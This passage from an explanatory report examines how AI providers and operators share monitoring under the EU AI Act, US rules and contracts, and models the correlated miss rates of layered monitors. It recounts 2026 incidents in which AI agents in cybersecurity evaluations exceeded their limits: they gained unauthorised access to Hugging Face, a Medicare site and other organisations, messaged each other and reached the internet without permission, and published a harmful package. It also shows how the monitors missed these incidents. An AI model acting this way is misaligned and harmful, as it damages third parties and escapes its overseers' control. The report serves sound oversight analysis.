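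The second weak point is that operators and providers each keep only the logs "under their control". If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the bank may control logs of little more than the agent's recommendation and the clerk's decision. The vendor has to keep the other logs, but Article 26 doesn't entitle the bank to see them. The authority can ask the vendor for logs, but only those under the vendor's control.

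Some records may fall outside both duties. The model company may hold the full reasoning behind a recommendation, or a safety verdict it never passed on. Because it supplies a component, it doesn't have the log-keeping duties of the agent's provider, and a zero-data-retention contract may require it to delete the text.

Six months can also be too short. The bank would take almost 14 months to collect enough complaints for the lending test described earlier. If it kept logs only for the minimum period, it would by then have deleted the logs for the first eight months of complaints. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with a minimum of six months, so there is a good argument that a credit system needs longer. However, data protection law may limit how long the bank can keep the logs.

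### When the duties start

The "Digital Omnibus on AI", the amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, changed several dates.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on providers' monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including the bank's |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems tied to products in Annex I |
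| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73, which require providers to monitor and report, apply. In its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* page, which tracks changes in the law, reports that both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026 for systems in products covered by the first part of Annex I.

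The amended text supports the earlier date. Article 113 applies the whole Act from 2 August 2026 except for the parts it lists, and the later dates cover only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which isn't on the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains in its recitals that the delay was made because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready for the obligations in those three sections. That explanation doesn't mention reporting.

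The Omnibus also deleted a sentence that had delayed the rule for Annex I products, and its "corresponding obligations", until August 2027. Without that sentence, nothing in Article 113 delays reporting for those products beyond August 2026.

However, Latvijas Banka's dates may be closer to what happens in practice. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Until it applies, a vendor can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so there is nothing to report. Article 72 has a similar difficulty, because it requires providers to check compliance with technical requirements that don't apply yet. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful how far an authority could enforce them before the classification rules apply.

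Article 26 is in a postponed section. Even if the duties are enforceable, the vendor might therefore have to report an incident to the authorities in early 2027 while the bank has no duty under the Act to tell the vendor about it.

Providers will have little time to use the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which is due three months before the Annex III duties begin. The original Act called for a compulsory template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with a voluntary one, to let providers design monitoring that suits their organisation. This flexibility may help the vendor, but the bank could receive data requests in a different format from each supplier.

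Under the Omnibus's recitals, a type of system lawfully on the market before the rules start can stay there without new obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The relevant recital has no guidance on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. If the bank's agent changes models twice a year, whether the bank has any duties under Article 26 in 2028 could depend on this.

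### Three arrangements in the United States

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which places duties on US federal agencies that use AI. It covers "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They must stop any use that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

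Under the memo, agencies should look for changes in the system, its data and its context. The vendor's instructions don't limit this monitoring, so the memo avoids the AI Act's first weak point. But it can't directly bind the agencies' suppliers, so under a companion memo on procurement, M-25-22, agencies should put terms on testing, monitoring and new AI features into their contracts. Neither memo has an equivalent to the AI Act's compulsory report from a provider to a regulator.

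US banking supervisors have likewise held banks responsible for the models they buy. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to apply the same principles to a vendor's model as to their own. A bank was to ask for evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the model, monitor its performance using the bank's own outcomes, and prepare in case the vendor withdrew it. Supervisors revised this guidance in 2026, so the 2011 version shows their past approach rather than current requirements.

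The bank's own outcomes are a better starting point than a vendor's instructions, for the same reason that hospitals need to test a sepsis model on their own patients. But the 2011 guidance defined models more narrowly, as methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. That describes a credit score well but not an agent that reads documents and drafts a refusal. The guidance also left the bank to negotiate with the vendor for its information.

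Medical devices come closest to a complete reporting chain. When a hospital learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death, US rules require it to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days. The hospital must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

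This arrangement lets the manufacturer compare reports from many hospitals, and the FDA can notice if a manufacturer hasn't reported a death that a hospital has. The arrangement works only if someone suspects the device. A broken pump has an obvious fault, but if a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and the patient dies, the staff may attribute the death to sepsis without suspecting the model. Hospitals also don't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, so the manufacturer may miss early warnings. The rules cover only products that the law treats as medical devices, which leaves out much of the software a hospital uses.

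### What contracts have to add

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This requirement would cover the vendor and the model company, but not the vendor and the bank. If the bank had built the agent itself, it would be the provider and could demand such an agreement from the model company, so in this respect it would have a stronger legal position than it does as a buyer.

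The Omnibus also strengthened the position of a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must give that company technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not make its system high-risk. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to update their supplier, integration and reseller contracts to reflect the new duties.

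The bank would have to negotiate most of its own protection. The figures in the last column are examples, not legal requirements.

| Term | What the Act leaves open | What the bank could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | The operator's access to logs held by others | All records of a named application within two days, kept for 18 months |
| Notice of changes | Advance warning of most changes made after the sale | 30 days' notice, with the old and new versions both available |
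| Incident contacts | Whom to call, and who answers at weekends | A named contact at all hours, and warnings about faults at other customers |
| Audit rights | Any right for the operator to inspect the provider | A yearly independent audit, and permission to run its own tests |

The instructions for use must describe the changes the provider planned at the outset and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. But the bank might not learn from them that the vendor is about to switch to a cheaper model. If the bank had a month's notice and both versions were running, it could run the same past cases through each and compare refusals by group before the switch affected any customer.

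The contract needs different wording on log access when the supplier keeps no data. A clause requiring the supplier to keep records for 18 months would conflict with its promise to delete them at once. The bank could instead keep its own records by asking the supplier to include the exact model version, any available reasoning and any safety verdict with each reply. The contract should also require every supplier to stop routine deletion after an incident, because evidence may otherwise be lost while the companies discuss who was at fault.

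Incident contacts have to work in both directions. Under the Act, a provider that finds its system doesn't comply must correct it and, where applicable, inform operators. A vendor that is still deciding whether a single complaint from another bank is justified may not think this duty applies yet. A contract can set a lower threshold, such as requiring the vendor to warn the operator within three days of any credible report of discrimination. The vendor could leave out the other bank's name.

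Providers have reasonable objections to audit rights. If 500 customers each send inspectors, the provider will spend much of its time receiving them, and one bank's inspector might see another bank's data. One independent audit, with the results available to every customer, would meet both objections. Authorities have stronger powers than any customer is likely to obtain. They can examine a provider's documentation and training data and, if other methods are not enough, its source code.

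A small operator may have to accept the supplier's standard terms without these additions. The Act allows the AI Office to publish free model terms, but these are for contracts between providers and their component suppliers. Trade associations could draft similar terms for operators. A small firm that can't get notice of changes can still watch for them with the cheap tests described earlier, but it will detect them only after they happen.

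### Whether shared duties leave nobody responsible

When the work is divided, each party can blame another for a failure. If a newspaper reports the surname fault, the bank can say that it ran every check in the instructions. The vendor can say that the bank never sent it any figures on refusals, and the model company can say that it sold a general-purpose model, not a credit system. Each statement may be true. Gaube and colleagues' hiring case involved the same risk within a single organisation.

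Making one party responsible for everything would avoid disputes over who is responsible, but that party would still need information and repairs that only the others can supply. The US federal and banking arrangements make the operator responsible, who must then get the necessary information through contracts.

The objection is stronger against some parts of the AI Act than others. A duty is hard to evade if it has one named owner, a deadline, and someone to take over if the owner fails. Incident reporting has all of these under the draft guidance, since the vendor must report within a fixed time and the bank takes over if the vendor doesn't answer. The bank informs the authority separately, so the authority can ask why the vendor's report hasn't arrived.

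The vendor and the bank must each keep the logs they control, but nothing replaces records that neither controls. They also share the choice of what to monitor, because the vendor writes the instructions and the bank sees the results. Both could meet their logging and monitoring duties without anyone noticing a fault.

The bank and the vendor could reduce that risk by listing each task with one owner before the agent goes live. For the surname fault, they might assign the bank's head of complaints to compare refusals by group every month, and a named engineer at the vendor to answer within a day. They could then test the arrangement with an invented incident on a Friday evening. If nobody at the vendor reads the bank's message until Monday, the 24 hours will have passed, and in a real incident the bank would have to make the vendor's report itself under the draft guidance.

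## Whether a second layer catches what the first misses

When the bank and its vendor both monitor the same agent, the second monitor is worth paying for only if it catches failures the first misses. Their separate miss rates aren't enough to determine this, because both may miss the same failures.

### Combining two miss rates

Suppose the provider misses 40% of an agent's failures and the operator misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the operator is as likely to catch a failure the provider missed as any other, so together they miss $0.4 \times 0.3 = 12\%$ of failures.

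But the operator might instead catch everything the provider catches, plus a quarter of what the provider misses. The operator would still miss 30% of failures, and the provider would miss all of those too, so the same 30% would go undetected if the provider stopped monitoring.

The general formula, for miss rates $p$ and $q$, is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two parties' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the same failures tend to get past both. With $\rho = 0.5$, the calculation is $0.12 + 0.5 \times 0.2245$, or about 23%. The last column of the table applies these rates to the bank's 1,460 serious errors a year.

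| How the misses relate | Correlation | Both miss | Share of the provider's misses that the operator catches | Errors a year that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the same failure | –0.53 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 12% | 70% | 175 |
| Partly overlapping | 0.5 | 23% | 42% | 339 |
| Provider misses everything the operator misses | 0.80 | 30% | 25% | 438 |

The correlation can't reach 1 here because the two miss rates differ. The fourth column is the most useful to an operator deciding whether to monitor. At a correlation of 0.5, an operator that catches 70% of all failures catches only 42% of those the provider missed.

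The 40% is generous for the bank's wrongful refusals, since the provider probably misses nearly all of them. If the provider's miss rate $p$ is close to 1, the share that both layers miss is close to the other layer's miss rate $q$, however correlated their misses are.

The formula also treats the miss rates as fixed. If the bank's clerks check less carefully because they know the vendor is checking too, the bank's miss rate might rise from 30% to 50%. Even with independent misses, 20% of failures would then get past both parties.

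### What makes misses overlap

Two monitors can miss the same failure because they share a component or an assumption. If both use the agent's own language model as a judge, they may misread an ambiguous date in the same way. If both rely on the same log, neither can check anything the log leaves out. The vendor and the bank may both assume, for example, that overall accuracy is the figure to watch.

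Misses can overlap even when the monitors have nothing in common, because some failures are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all failures are easy and half are hard. The provider misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, while the operator misses 5% and 55%. Their overall miss rates are still 40% and 30%, and within each half their misses are independent. But the share both miss is

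$$0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.70 \times 0.55 = 19.5\%$$

instead of 12%. Buying a monitor from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independent misses.

Together, the two layers can miss fewer failures than they would if their misses were independent, as long as the operator catches the kinds of failure the provider tends to miss. Suppose that half of all failures are visible in the text and half only in what happens afterwards. The provider misses 10% of those in the text and 70% of the rest, while the operator misses 55% of those in the text and 5% of the rest. The overall miss rates are again 40% and 30%, but only 4.5% of failures get past both.

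This favours spending the bank's money on outcome data and local knowledge, which the provider lacks, over a second screen for harmful text.

The provider and the bank also have different incentives, so the provider looks for abuse of its service and the bank looks for fraud. But neither has much reason to look for wrongful refusals, so both could miss them for years, even if they are well motivated to monitor.

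In its technical report on an incident described below, OpenAI recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent" security controls. "Overlapping" here means that several controls cover the same danger. Such controls are independent only if they fail for different reasons.

### False alarms also add up

Suppose the bank reviews an application whenever either party flags it, and each party wrongly flags 2% of good applications. If the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is $1 - 0.98^2$, or 3.96%. The bank gets about 79 false alarms a day instead of 40. Reviewing the extra 39 at ten minutes each takes six and a half hours.

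Adding the bank's monitor to the provider's catches about 1.1 more of the four serious errors each day if the two monitors miss errors independently, but only 0.4 more if the provider's monitor misses everything the bank's misses. The staff time per extra error caught is nearly three times as high in the second case.

The bank could review only the applications that both parties flag. That would reduce false alarms to less than one a day, but if the two parties miss errors independently, the bank would catch only $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the errors, fewer than either party catches alone.

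### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about who notices an agent's failures, how quickly, and from what records, though none is a controlled comparison of layers of oversight.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, suffered an intrusion into its production systems from 11 to 13 July. The company noticed it through its own security records, which a language model sorts to separate real signals from everyday noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used or whose model it was. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

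OpenAI had been testing the agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, with some of its usual safeguards turned off to measure what the models could do. Staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI gives the following dates.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no shutdown |
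| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert led responders to a compromised internal system | Took the system offline, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Investigated, and linked its agents to the breach the next day |

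Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies made the link by comparing their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's server names. Until then, Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI didn't know the full extent of what its agents had done, though it had evidence that they were misbehaving.

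Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safety screens blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines. An operator that plans to investigate incidents with its provider's model might want to test beforehand whether the provider's safety screens will block its requests.

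In a separate case, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (or early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI found the incident after the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review stored records of its agents' work. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff read the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

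OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it should have responded better.

The emails also suggest how one party's mistake can spread to another. OpenAI's first message said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A government briefing on 18 September contained the same finding and rated the incident as low impact. Services Australia was meanwhile searching its own logs to confirm that the model had done nothing beyond what OpenAI described. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI was saying the model had retrieved credentials. The agency may have reached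 its early conclusion independently, but if it relied on OpenAI's account, its check was much less independent than it looked.

Anthropic started a similar review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 evaluation runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, and the earliest happened in April. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

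In some of these runs, the model had written in its reasoning that the target appeared to be real. The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for up to three or four months, and the company found it within two days of looking. A small random sample would probably have missed it. If staff had read 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six ($1 - 0.99^6$).

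An outside system caught part of one incident much sooner than Anthropic did. During its run, Claude published a harmful software package to a public registry, and the registry's automated security removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the package. Anthropic learned about the episode only from its own review.

| Incident | First to notice | Record | Delay | When the other party knew |
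|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, the target | Its own security records | At most five days | OpenAI recognised its agents' likely role on 20 July, after nine days |
| Access to the Medicare site, 18 June | OpenAI | Stored records of agents' runs | About eight weeks | Services Australia read the email after 12 weeks |
| Earliest access found by Anthropic, April | Anthropic | Stored transcripts | Three to four months | From 27 July, when Anthropic told them |
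| Harmful package | The software registry | Automated security checks | About an hour | Anthropic found it in its July review |

Srikumar and Nguyen mention another case, from March, in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before someone caught it. They don't say who caught it or what record revealed the problem, so the case is little help in comparing layers.

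The affected organisation noticed first in the Hugging Face case, but the company running the model did in the Medicare case and in at least two of Anthropic's three cases. A target sees only its own systems and may not recognise brief, unobtrusive access as unusual. The provider's stored transcripts contained more evidence, but nobody searched them until another company's disclosure prompted them to.

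### Detection without a response

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that a failure is caught once somebody notices it. OpenAI's alerts in June and July show a limit of that assumption, because on 27 June the run continued after somebody had noticed the failure.

This matters most for an agent that keeps looking for a way around a restriction. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of escaping both layers, the chance that at least one of ten attempts does so is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or 72%. But the agent gets ten attempts only if nobody stops it after an earlier one, so an operator that halts it at the first confirmed alert faces a much smaller risk with the same two monitors.

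OpenAI now expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also developing a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. Under such a rule, a false alarm can interrupt an experiment as well as take up someone's time, so the combined false alarm rate matters more. The bank would face the same trade-off if it paused its agent for every unresolved alert.

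OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and claims the expanded system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, and the written reasoning is a separate record from the network activity that triggered the June alert. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and one incident can't establish how often the monitor would miss something unfamiliar. An earlier warning also helps only if the people who receive it stop the run.

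### What these cases can't show

The table omits failures that nobody noticed. This biases the delays downwards, because a failure that is still undiscovered has a longer delay than any observed so far. On 22 July, Anthropic would have counted no such incidents among its evaluations. Two days later it counted three, although the old runs had not changed.

The cases also aren't independent. OpenAI's review, which uncovered the Medicare access, and Anthropic's review both followed the breach at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the breach, several of these incidents might have stayed hidden longer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

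These cases also don't test the arrangement that concerns the bank, in which a customer monitors its supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic were each both provider and operator, since they were running their own models in tests, and some or all of the usual safeguards were off. Someone outside the system noticed the Hugging Face intrusion, rather than a customer monitoring its supplier.

Some older cases come closer to showing that a second layer catches what the first misses. Users complained about Anthropic's serving faults and GPT-4o's flattery, and hospital researchers showed that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly. But these cases are well known because outsiders found something. A list of faults that providers fixed before any customer saw them would favour providers just as much, and most of those faults never become public.

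### Measuring the overlap

Comparing two parties' lists of failures can give a misleading answer too. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some twice and seeing how many turn up both times. Applied to failures, if the provider finds $n_1$, the operator finds $n_2$ and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The more the provider's and operator's misses overlap, the more complete their combined list of failures appears. Suppose there are 100 failures, of which the provider finds 60 and the operator 70. If their misses are independent, about 42 failures would be on both lists, and the estimated total would correctly be 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 53 would be on both lists. The two parties would then have found 77 different failures and would estimate a total of 79, so they would think they had missed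 two when they had missed 23.

Planted errors, described earlier for testing a single screen, avoid this problem because the total is known. The bank could run 100 of them past both monitors and count how many neither catches. If both miss 23, the true share missed by both could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. That would rule out the 12% expected if the misses were independent, but not the 30% expected if the provider misses everything the bank misses. The vendor would have to return its monitor's verdicts, and the result would apply only to errors like those the bank thought to plant.

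In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, paid testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11%. If the misses were independent, both together would miss about 9.5%, so adding a person would stop only another 1.5% of the commands. The actual gain could be anywhere from zero to 11%, depending on how many of the classifier's misses the testers rejected. To narrow that range, Anthropic would have to compare each tester's decision with the classifier's result on the same command.
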